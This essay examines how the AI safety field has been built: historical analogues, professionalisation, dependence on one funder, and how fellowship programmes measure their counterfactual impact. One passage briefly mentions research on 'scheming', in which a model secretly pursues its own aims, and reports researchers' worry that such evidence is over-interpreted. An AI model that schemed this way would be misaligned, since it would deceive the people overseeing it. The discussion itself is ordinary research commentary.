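The framework is a checklist, and a field that meets every item may still fail. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) reported that few fieldbuilding efforts were achieving impact at scale. Bridgespan has also changed the list. The six characteristics in *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* include a field-level agenda and public-sector systems but not shared identity or standards of practice. Funders can use either list to notice gaps, but not to determine which gap matters most.

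### How bioethics and law and economics grew

History offers some evidence on what helps a field grow. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) searched for cases using earlier work on philanthropy, an almanac of American giving and suggestions from colleagues. He mostly chose fields that had good sources and resembled AI risk research in 2016. Of the eight cases he lists in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, he studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. The others were cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

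Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that the medical profession mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time, so they were the available experts when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s.

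Philanthropists paid for much of the growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, and the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Staff at the Kennedy-funded institute wrote two of the field's most influential texts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders had spent $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the funders, but that they were also lucky.

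The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies but kept their authority over medical ethics, so bioethicists there had less influence. American doctors, by contrast, had left a jurisdiction empty, in Abbott's terms. On this account, money and training programmes could give a new profession authority only if someone else gave it up.

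AI safety's position looks more European. AI companies employ safety teams and publish their own safety policies. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that companies design these policies internally rather than through public deliberation, and that the policies determine which evaluations researchers build. Independent specialists therefore have to compete with the companies for authority, although many people on company safety teams belong to the same field.

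Law and economics, the use of economic analysis to study law, is a clearer case of donors deliberately changing an academic subject. Muehlhauser bases his account on Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement. The subject began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from a free-market foundation. Much of its later growth was the work of one organiser, Henry Manne, who raised money for:

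- seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors
- the first law-school centre for the subject
- a similar programme for federal judges, which 40 percent of them had attended by 1990
- fellowships for economists to take law degrees, after which 16 of the 33 fellows found academic jobs.

In the early 1980s, the John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars.

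It also helped that the field had many unanswered questions that researchers could make progress on. A later dean of Chicago's law school remembered that revolutionary work was easy because hardly anyone had applied economics to subjects such as bankruptcy. Donors would probably have achieved much less in a field with fewer such questions.

Other parts of the conservative legal movement did badly at first, even though the political climate was the same. Its early public-interest law firms each covered a region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop their principles when profits were at stake. A 1980 report for one foundation recommended organising by issue, depending less on business and competing over ideas in universities. Several foundations changed their grants accordingly, and the movement's later organisations were much more successful. AI safety could have the same problem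 with its funders, because much of its money will come from wealth made in AI.

### Fields that stayed small

Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology aims to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Muehlhauser noticed that supporters of both publicised their ideas widely before doing much scientific work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then tried to exclude them. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed a professional society's rules to block cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser stresses that the two fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

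AI safety had a similar start. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose popular writing, including Harry Potter fan fiction, drew in many of today's researchers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". Unlike cryonics, AI safety now attracts plenty of computer science students. Its founders' central prediction, that AI would become very capable, also looks much more plausible than it used to, and that may have mattered more than anything fieldbuilders did.

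### Why success stories mislead

Muehlhauser concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding conferences, fellowships and professorships, "have been tried, and those methods often work". His cases show that fields using these methods can succeed, but not how often the methods lead to success.

Suppose donors fund fellowships in 80 of 100 young fields, and 10 percent of fields flourish whether they have fellowships or not. Eight of the ten successful fields will have had fellowships. Someone who studies only those ten might conclude that fellowships are important, even though they made no difference. To see the mistake, they would also have to count the 72 fields that had fellowships and failed.

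Muehlhauser's collection is better than most in that it includes two fields that stayed small. But he drew some candidates from a casebook of foundations' successes, and he preferred cases with good written histories, which people rarely write about fields that disappeared. In an earlier review of that casebook, Coefficient Giving found that the choice of sector seemed to matter most, and that a foundation's strategy within its sector seemed crucial to success in few if any cases.

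The comparisons within his cases are more informative. American and European medicine faced similar technologies, and the conservative legal movement's early and later organisations had similar aims. They suggest that a field's effect depends on whether there is room for its expertise and how it organises itself, as well as on its funding. But each is a single comparison, and the things compared also differed in many other ways.

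### What professionalisation would bring

A credential is portable if employers who have never met the holder trust it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A good credential does some of that vetting in advance. Researchers in other fields use publications for this, but *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out the case for the new journal, notes that safety workshops don't provide formal publications that help with a career. For operations staff, effective altruism fellowships once served roughly the same purpose. Employers have come to interpret those fellowships less consistently as the field has moved away from effective altruism, and nothing has really replaced them.

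Shared standards also help knowledge outlast the people who produced it, through written records within organisations and a literature across the field that newcomers know they should read. Some natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic venues.

Credibility with governments may be the largest benefit of professionalisation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and years of training earn scientists public trust, and cites a survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey doesn't show that peer review is the reason for that confidence. Credentials matter directly for some government posts, which require a law or policy degree.

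Peer review delays publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. A paper may be of little use if companies have replaced the model it studies by the time it is reviewed. Researchers could instead publish first and have their work reviewed afterwards, and the new journal requires authors to post a preprint.

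Formal credentials can also keep good people out. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships already accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that some leave places empty. If employers started to require a fellowship, a slightly unlucky application could end someone's chances in the field. But informal systems can be just as closed, and outsiders can find it harder to learn what they require than what an exam requires. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers discuss their work, people have to earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough.

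### Whether the field thinks too much alike

The best-known sociological study of the field is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2023). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions.

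On their account, community-building and research reinforce each other. A student joins a reading group, adopts the community's way of thinking about AI, gets career advice from it and takes a job at an AI company. The student then reads and writes research aimed at that community. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas gain influence there. Fieldbuilding therefore affects what people in the field believe as well as how many there are.

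Ahmed and colleagues studied the field around the time Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was paying for much of its expansion, and the field has changed a good deal since. Their study appeared in a special issue of a journal that Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes as critical of the industry's influence. They chose not to examine other communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than those communities. People who learned their beliefs from each other may still be right, but the study gives a good reason to look for independent checks on those beliefs.

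*Whose Safety?* goes further than earlier critics, repeating an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's intellectual roots are connected to eugenics. This claim is about where ideas came from, and it would not settle whether a particular test of a model is reliable.

People in the field have said little in direct reply to the study. When someone posted it on the forum LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which addressed its argument. One reader found the introduction hard to follow, and another discussed the formatting.

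Their answers to the general charge of insularity are more useful. Some say that working with familiar people is efficient when time is short. Krueger reports that researchers outside universities told him they didn't publish in mainstream venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write the papers, or were too busy. Training and editors could solve the last two problems. The first reason is harder to defend, since people who already work together are poorly placed to notice an error they share.

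A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. They take the risk of scheming seriously, but think a close-knit group of worried people is especially likely to over-interpret the evidence.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. His complaint is evidence that people in the field don't all think alike, but also that a few people have a lot of influence over what the field works on. Transformer's criticism of the field's funding ties goes against its own interest, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

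### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 percent of the money listed for 2025 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and about 56 percent of the amount expected for 2026. Longview Philanthropy's giving is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. Funding is probably becoming less concentrated, but the existence of other funders doesn't make an organisation less dependent on Coefficient Giving if most of its budget still comes from there.

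Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that this concentration makes the field fragile. An organisation's survival can depend on one grantmaker's uncertain decision. A scandal or financial loss at the funder would hurt everyone at once, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale. A dominant funder also influences plans that it never sees. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he would gain from the change he recommends, since he advises donors for a living and runs a small fund.

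He also gives the counterarguments that new funders would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse decisions at first and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer. In an invented example, each funder has a 50 percent chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful one.

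| Independent funders | Chance that the good project gets money | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 54% |

Going from one funder to four gets most of the good projects funded, but going from four to 15 adds few more and makes the harmful project much more likely to get money. Lewars expects fewer than 15 large funders and thinks they could reduce this danger by sharing their assessments, although funders who always followed each other's advice would behave like one funder again. The best number also depends on the type of project, because a bad training course wastes money, while a project that publishes dangerous information could do lasting damage.

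Having more funders would not necessarily make funding more independent. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Foundations with most of their wealth in AI shares would lose money together in a crash, and they might hesitate to support work that would lower the value of those shares. Some funders would need to get their money from other sources or sell their AI shares early to protect the field against this.

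### Whether it will happen by itself

People who run AI safety organisations disagree about whether the field needs help to professionalise. Some expect it to professionalise mostly through growth, as a larger and better-known field attracts older and more experienced people from a wider range of backgrounds. Others think the field's reliance on referrals for hiring sustains itself, because people hired that way recommend others from the same network.

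Third, the difficulty may be useful, because people who find their own way in despite the confusion may be unusually capable and determined. But it would also favour those who can afford months without pay.

Growth has brought the field much more interest from university students and a wider range of subjects. But the field had over a thousand full-time workers before it began to set up a journal for alignment research, and a philanthropic fund paid for the journal's first year. Everyone benefits from a journal or a common standard whether or not they helped to create it, so each organisation has a reason to leave the work to others. Muehlhauser quotes Teles making a similar point about the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Teles thought that without it, the conservative legal movement would have produced such shared benefits haphazardly, if at all.

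Deliberate fieldbuilding therefore seems most worthwhile for things that no single employer would pay for, such as shared assessments or published procedures. Experienced managers may join the field without it if employers are willing to hire them. If the field doubles but the share of new staff with no earlier connection to their employer stays flat, growth alone isn't opening the field to outsiders.

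Bioethics took about 15 years to get from its first major institute to required courses at most American medical schools, and neoliberalism took about four decades to get from a meeting of 26 scholars to political power. People who expect the decisive period for AI to come within a few years have little reason to build a profession that slowly. They could still agree on a shared reference form or a standard for outside checks within months.

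## What programmes have shown about their own effect

Most fieldbuilding programmes aim to place people within a year or two, and several have run long enough to count the results. They usually report how many of their participants now work in AI safety, but a funder needs to know the programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a single placement, this depends on whether the person would have entered the field anyway, and on their replaceability, meaning whether someone else would have filled the post equally well.

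### Working through one placement

In an invented example, a civil servant completes a policy fellowship and then spends two years as an analyst at an AI safety think tank. The table shows what the field gains under each combination of answers, assuming that anyone who misses out on a job leaves the field.

| Would she have entered anyway? | Would someone else have done this job as well? | What happens without the fellowship | Gain from the fellowship |
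|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | She stays in the civil service and the post stays empty | 24 months of work |
| No | Yes | An equally good runner-up gets the job | None |
| Yes | No | She takes a job elsewhere in the field that an equally good candidate also wanted, and this post stays empty | 24 months of work |
| Yes | Yes | She takes the job elsewhere, and an equally good runner-up gets this one | None |

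Moving someone within the field can therefore be worth as much as bringing in a newcomer, if she leaves a job that is easy to fill for one that is hard to fill. But if she would have found the new job without the fellowship, the gain is zero. The fellowship would record one successful placement in every case.

In practice, the gain is a matter of degree. If the runner-up would have been three-quarters as useful, the gain is a quarter of 24 months, or six months. The gain also depends on the person's old job, since a civil servant who was already drafting rules for AI gives up useful work when she leaves.

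A fellowship may also just get someone into a job sooner. If they would have found the same job nine months later, and it would have stayed empty until then, the gain is nine months of work. This seems to be common. Asya Bergal quotes a grantmaker who would probably have found a way into AI governance eventually, but who credits a career grant and GovAI's fellowship with making them useful much faster.

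Nearly all the published evidence comes from participants. They can help answer the first question, but only employers know who else they could have hired.

### What people in the field say influenced them

The largest study is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 60 percent of respondents listed something Bergal's team was funding as one of their top four influences. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 82 of the 329 people in the results table named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, 38 named an effective altruism conference and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

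Bergal lists several reasons for caution. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through fieldbuilding organisations, whose contacts are likely to think well of them. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

The answers also mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, so they provide little evidence about some of the programmes that now receive the most money. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course. MATS had barely started, so its low count doesn't show that it was ineffective. The survey is mainly evidence about university groups and career advice as they were several years ago.

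The most serious problem is that the survey leaves out nearly everyone who did not enter AI safety, just as histories of successful fields leave out the fields that failed. Suppose 1,000 students attend a university group and 50 of them go on to work in AI safety, while another 50 people enter from universities without a group. In a survey of these 100 people, half would say they had attended a group, however many similar students there were at the universities without one. If there were 1,000, people entered at the same rate with or without a group, so the groups probably made no difference. If there were 4,000, those who attended a group were four times as likely to enter.

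A survey of people working in the field would also be unlikely to include anyone who left because a programme had put them off. One former MATS fellow said in a different survey that the experience had been slightly negative and had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community.

Respondents can describe effects on their own lives that a headcount can't show. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research told Bergal that without Harvard's student AI safety group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused", and that a conversation at one of its retreats probably led to his current job. Bergal says she chose such stories partly because they were successes. They show that a programme can change someone's career, but not how often it does. Still, it would have been a bad sign if hardly anyone in the field had named a programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and the survey rules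 that out.

### Surveys of former fellows

A programme can avoid part of this problem by following up everyone who took part, including those who left the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ended in the summer of 2023. Seventy-two, or 46 percent, replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

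These figures add up to 78 percent, but more than half of the alumni did not reply. The true share would be about 36 percent if none of those who did not reply worked on alignment, and about 90 percent if all of them did. Alumni with good news may have been more likely to reply.

In the survey, only one respondent worked on AI capabilities, compared with about 35 employed or interning in alignment and control. MATS's longer-term career data later showed about eight safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The two sources cover different people and may define the jobs differently, but the gap suggests the survey gave too favourable a picture.

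MATS asked fellows whether their publication would have happened without the programme, and 78 percent said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. The two answers mean very different things, because someone who sees a one in ten chance that they would not have written the paper could honestly choose "possibly". Without MATS, a fellow might also have written a different paper. Ten percent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

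Thirty percent would have taken part without any stipend. An evaluation specialist who later audited the field's programmes thought this might be the most significant finding, because such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. It is a sign that MATS selects very committed people. But they may have been willing to work unpaid because they thought they couldn't get the same mentoring elsewhere, in which case the programme could have made a large difference to them.

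The 2025 survey is harder to interpret. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 replies but gave no response rate, and it described the results as evidence about the upper bound of the programme's effect. The share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 percent or more in the text, but between 83 and 100 percent for every cohort in the table. The table also puts 94 percent of one cohort of 18 people at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

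In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS selects some of the strongest applicants in the field and gives no figures for similar people who did not take part, so these outcomes do not show how much difference the programme made. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in September 2026 that it was working on an updated analysis of its impact, but MATS does not seem to have published this yet.

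### Counting placements without a survey

Kairos counted outcomes without relying on replies from alumni. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and staff checked each apparent success by hand. Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. It calls the count conservative. Its definition is narrower than MATS's because it excludes independent researchers.

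Kairos does not say how many participants these 80 came from. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, so the share could be small, although many recent participants have not had time to find a job.

Kairos believes that a large fraction of the placements are mainly due to its work. It cites its focus on newcomers to the field, surveys before and after its programmes, and the many participants who had been through no other AI safety programme. Other programmes can't explain those participants' placements, but without Kairos they might still have read a few books and applied for jobs on their own. Kairos could probably make a stronger case for university groups than for SPAR, since SPAR's applicants are already interested enough in the subject to apply to work with a safety researcher.

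Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person's career. Marius Hobbhahn had a personal research grant and a place at MATS before founding Apollo Research, and he says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp, a short programme for newcomers to research, counts two Apollo founders and four other staff among its alumni's achievements. Both programmes could be right, because a career can depend on both. But a funder who adds their totals together will count some careers twice.

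### The cost of an added researcher

AI Safety Camp forms teams that work with a mentor on a research project for a few weeks. Unlike most programmes, it commissioned an outside assessment. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research estimated how many AI safety researchers would not have joined the field without the camp.

Of the 101 participants tracked from three online camps, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. Excluding them left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

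A survey gave a wider range. Four of the 24 people who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which is 17 percent of respondents but only 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if nobody else would have said the same. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. They then divided the camp's proposed yearly budget by the number of researchers it would add, assuming 100 participants a year.

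| Yearly budget | If 5 percent become added researchers | If 10 percent do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

They treat $12,000 and $30,000 as their middle estimates. But the organisers know how much they are spending, so it makes more sense to give separate ranges for cheap and expensive camps. A cheap camp would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per added researcher, and an expensive one $30,000 to $60,000. At the survey's lowest rate, these costs would rise to about $38,000 and $188,000 respectively.

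Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many people had clearly changed direction. That makes the result a little more convincing. However, Arb's two directors had attended the camp and have friends in its community, and they and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication. The report names one of the directors as a typical researcher the camp had produced.

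The bigger weakness is that Holton and Yagudin compared participants only with their own past. Someone interested enough to spend weeks on a safety project might well have published a first paper within a few years anyway. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge this and tried to address it by judging each career individually, but they did not compare participants with similar people who had not attended. They may also have underestimated the camp's effect, since some of the experienced researchers they excluded may have moved into safety because of it.

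Even an accurate cost per added researcher answers only the first counterfactual question. Holton and Yagudin note that a funder may not value new researchers if the field isn't short of them. Employers now say that junior researchers are plentiful, so the field may not need more of them, even at $12,000 each. A camp that produced one research manager for $60,000 might be a better use of money than one that produced five junior researchers for the same amount.

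The figures are also unsuitable for comparing programmes with different aims. Replying to the assessment, Kidd said that much of MATS's impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway. Such a programme could add few new researchers and still add many years of research. He suggested judging each programme by how well it moves people through its own stage of the pipeline. An organiser of the camp rejected the idea of a pipeline, because people join at many stages, and someone who had led a project one year returned as an ordinary participant the next.

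### Adjusting placements for what would have happened anyway

Animal charities face the same problem, and Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC), a careers service, has tried to discount its placements openly. It interviews people who found jobs through its services and converts their answers into "importance- and counterfactuals-adjusted placements". One adjusted placement is roughly as good as making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an effective animal charity.

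The interviews cover how each person was searching for work, how AAC helped, and whether they came across the job in any other way. One woman had spent nearly 30 years in sales and account management for media companies. She wasn't actively looking for work and was confident she would not have applied for her new fundraising job without AAC's encouragement. Another person found a job on AAC's job board but later saw a French effective altruism group advertise it too, so she might have heard about it anyway. But she thought she might not have applied if an AAC course had not already made her consider such work.

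These questions are better than asking whether a service made a difference, because people can usually remember where else they saw an advertisement. For 2021 and the first half of 2022, AAC counted eight people who had found jobs through its board as 2.7 adjusted placements, and four who had found jobs through its recruitment service as 1.4. By its own estimate, the average known placement was worth about a third of an ideal one. AAC was applying to a charity evaluator at the time, which gave it a reason to make generous estimates.

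The measure combines two judgements in one number. A placement might score one-third because the job was important but the person would probably have found it anyway, or because the job mattered less but the person would never have found it otherwise. These cases call for different improvements, so publishing the two scores separately would be more useful.

Candidates also can't say how good the runner-up was. AAC came closer to an answer by asking charities about its recruitment advice, and six of the eight that replied thought the advice had led them to hire a somewhat better person. AI safety programmes could use both sets of questions with little effort. Someone would still have to judge how much to subtract from a programme's estimated effect, but readers could see the reasons and disagree.

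### Cost-effectiveness models

A cost-effectiveness model combines all these judgements into an estimate of benefit per dollar. The most detailed public example is from the Center for AI Safety, a research and fieldbuilding nonprofit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is equivalent to a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability. The scientist is assumed to be at peak productivity and to study something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

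For each participant, the model calculates:

research years = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ (*h* × *v* × *p* × *d* × *s*) d*t*

- *e* is the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's. Professors count as 10, scientists as 1, and engineers and PhD students as 0.1.
- *a* is the person's research ability.
- *h* is the share of the year they spend on research.
- *v* is the relevance of their topic to safety.
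- *p* is their productivity compared with its peak.
- *d* is a discount for work done later.
- *s* is the chance that they are still working in AI.

The integral adds up the yearly values over 60 years. The model calculates this total with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, starts in two years' time and works until year 60. Each therefore contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, or 11.6 for all ten. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety, so all 11.6 years count as benefit, which is 58 research years per $1 million. If half of them would have chosen equally relevant research anyway, the result falls to 29. The answer to the first counterfactual question is an assumption in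 the model, so the calculation can't test it.

The full model adds realistic details one stage at a time. The table shows research years per $1 million at each stage for a university group, a stipend scheme for undergraduate researchers, a summer course in safety, and the Atlas Fellowship, a costly programme for high school students.

| Details included so far | University group | Research stipends | Summer course | Atlas Fellowship |
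|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 520 | 560 | 190 | 15 |
| Chances of a research career and value of each role | 470 | 2,600 | 270 | 39 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 2,800 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 140 | 340 | 19 | 4.7 |

The estimate for stipends rises to 32 times its starting value and then falls by a factor of about 50. The fall is largely due to the time discount, which reduces the value of research by 20 percent for each year it is delayed. At that rate, work done eight years from now is worth about 17 percent of what it would be worth today. Changing the discount mostly affects the four programmes alike, but it can move the university group from first place to joint last because some of its members are PhD students who will produce research sooner.

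The choice between two plausible views about which research topics are useful matters even more, and can change a result by a factor of 1,000. The Center for AI Safety describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses, most of them made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. It could not discuss the figures for Atlas with the programme's main organisers because they were too busy.

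The results for professionals can depend heavily on a guess about a small effect. The Center for AI Safety estimated that a social event at a machine learning conference, which cost about $5,200, produced 150 research years. That is 29,000 per $1 million, or about 170 times as much as funding an outstanding scientist to do safety research for a year. The event cost only about $15 per person, and the model assumes that attendees would shift their later research very slightly towards safety. If they didn't, the benefit was close to zero. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that social events are hard to scale up, and recommended tracking what people work on before and after a programme.

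Modellers can also get very different results from the same evidence. In the discussion of the AI Safety Camp assessment, Holton first estimated that the camp produced about 333 research years per $1 million, assuming that each new researcher would work for ten years. After another commenter pointed out that this ignored the 20 percent discount and the lower value given to engineers, Holton revised the estimate to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people started work would halve that figure.

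For projects that strengthen organisations, this kind of model has two more serious gaps. It has no term for the person who would otherwise have had the participant's job, so it leaves out the second counterfactual question. It also counts only research. A policy adviser would score zero, and so would an operations lead who frees ten days of researchers' time a week, unless someone added that time by hand. A funder who ranked projects by research years would therefore favour training researchers even if the field were badly short of managers.

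The models are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two funders who differ over a university group can use them to see whether they disagree about how many careers it changes, how valuable those careers are or how soon the work is needed. The models can't replace the missing evidence on any of these points.

### The audit of 17 programmes

In September 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and unconnected to any of the programmes checked what 17 of them had published about their results. None had published a comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two stated the limits of their method next to their main figure, and one gave the full cost per outcome.

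Some of the most favourable figures came with the least explanation. BlueDot said that 25 percent of its graduates found impactful roles within six months, but did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, said in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70 percent in an appeal for donations, but included the underlying numbers, 58 out of 83.

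The audit's 17 entries cover only 14 organisations, because they include both Kairos and three of the programmes it runs. The audit also covers only what the organisations had published. But its main result is simple to check, and none of the people who replied named a comparison group that it had missed.

The auditor thought that rigour seemed to fall as funding rose, since AI Safety Camp had a small budget and was the only programme that had published an outside assessment. Kidd believed instead that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He also noted that MATS has the most money of these programmes and shares a lot of data. If he is right about the camp, donors could get more evidence by making it a condition of their grants.

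Kidd's main defence of MATS was that it aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. He argued that its fellows would take a full-time job at a leading organisation if they could get one, so their joining MATS suggests they had no better option at the time. This is a good reason to think the programme helps them, but it doesn't show by how much, and a programme whose purpose is speed should be able to say how many months it saves. It also doesn't show whether their eventual employers would have found someone just as good.

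Others replied that counting placements misses some of what programmes do. A selective fellowship saves employers work by screening applicants, and it may introduce people who later start an organisation together. It can also persuade someone with management experience to run a team instead of starting again as a junior researcher. The auditor agreed that screening was a service to employers and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. These benefits justify measuring more outcomes, and a programme that relies on them should say so in advance.

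Funders may know more about programmes' effects than the public does. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but had never shared the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. A commenter wished it would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million. Outsiders can't tell whether these studies include a comparison group. Grantmakers also usually want to know which available grant looks best, which is a different question from how much a past programme changed.

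After a funding round for programmes that help people into high-impact careers, Coefficient Giving published an estimate that each dollar it granted would create about $5,500 of social benefit. This is a forecast, and there are no results yet to check it against. Before the same round, Coefficient Giving had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25 percent, and it received almost 500. It was open about that mistake, but the effect of a careers programme is much harder to predict than the number of applications, and an error in that forecast could go unnoticed for years.

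Kidd agreed that independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than relying on funders, and said he would fund it himself if that were not a conflict of interest. He worried that evaluators would need a deep understanding of AI safety, which is scarce, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in extinction risk and short-term measures may mislead. These problems make it hard to judge whether a fellow's research was worth doing, but they matter much less for finding out whether participants are more likely to be working in the field two years later, or whether they got there sooner.

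The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, the full cost per outcome and the limits of the method. It had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

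## Studies that could measure the effect

ML4Good could use rejected applicants as its comparison group. Most AI safety programmes reject far more applicants than they accept, and they already have those applicants' scores and contact details. The most useful are those who scored just below the cutoff, because they differ little from the lowest-scoring applicants who got in. A programme could look up both groups 18 months later and count how many in each work full time on AI safety.

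### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

In an invented example, a fellowship accepts everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100 on the application. With or without the fellowship, applicants are one percentage point more likely to enter the field for each extra point they score. The fellowship raises their chance by 15 percentage points. Accepted applicants score 80 on average and rejected applicants score 50. In the end, 65 percent of accepted applicants and 20 percent of rejected applicants enter the field. The gap is 45 percentage points, three times the fellowship's true effect.

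Comparing only people within five points of the cutoff shrinks the gap to about 20 points. This is much closer to the true effect but still slightly too high, because those who got in scored about five points more than those who didn't.

Regression discontinuity corrects for this remaining difference. An analyst plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the accepted ones, and extends both lines to the cutoff. In the example, the line for rejected applicants reaches 40 percent at a score of 70, and the line for accepted applicants starts at 55 percent. The 15 percentage-point jump is the effect of the fellowship, as long as nothing else changes suddenly at that score.

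If selectors know the cutoff and raise their favourites' scores above it, people just above and just below will differ in more than whether they received the fellowship. An analyst can check for this by looking for an unusual number of scores just above 70, or for differences in experience between the two groups. Noise in application scores makes it harder to choose fellows, but it helps this kind of study because it makes landing above or below the cutoff partly a matter of luck.

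A near-miss study estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that its camps exist mainly for the best three of 15 participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a near-miss study would never compare those three with anyone. The evaluation specialist who audited the programmes replied to a similar comment that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. Neither side had data on this. A funder can use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to decide whether the programme should exist.

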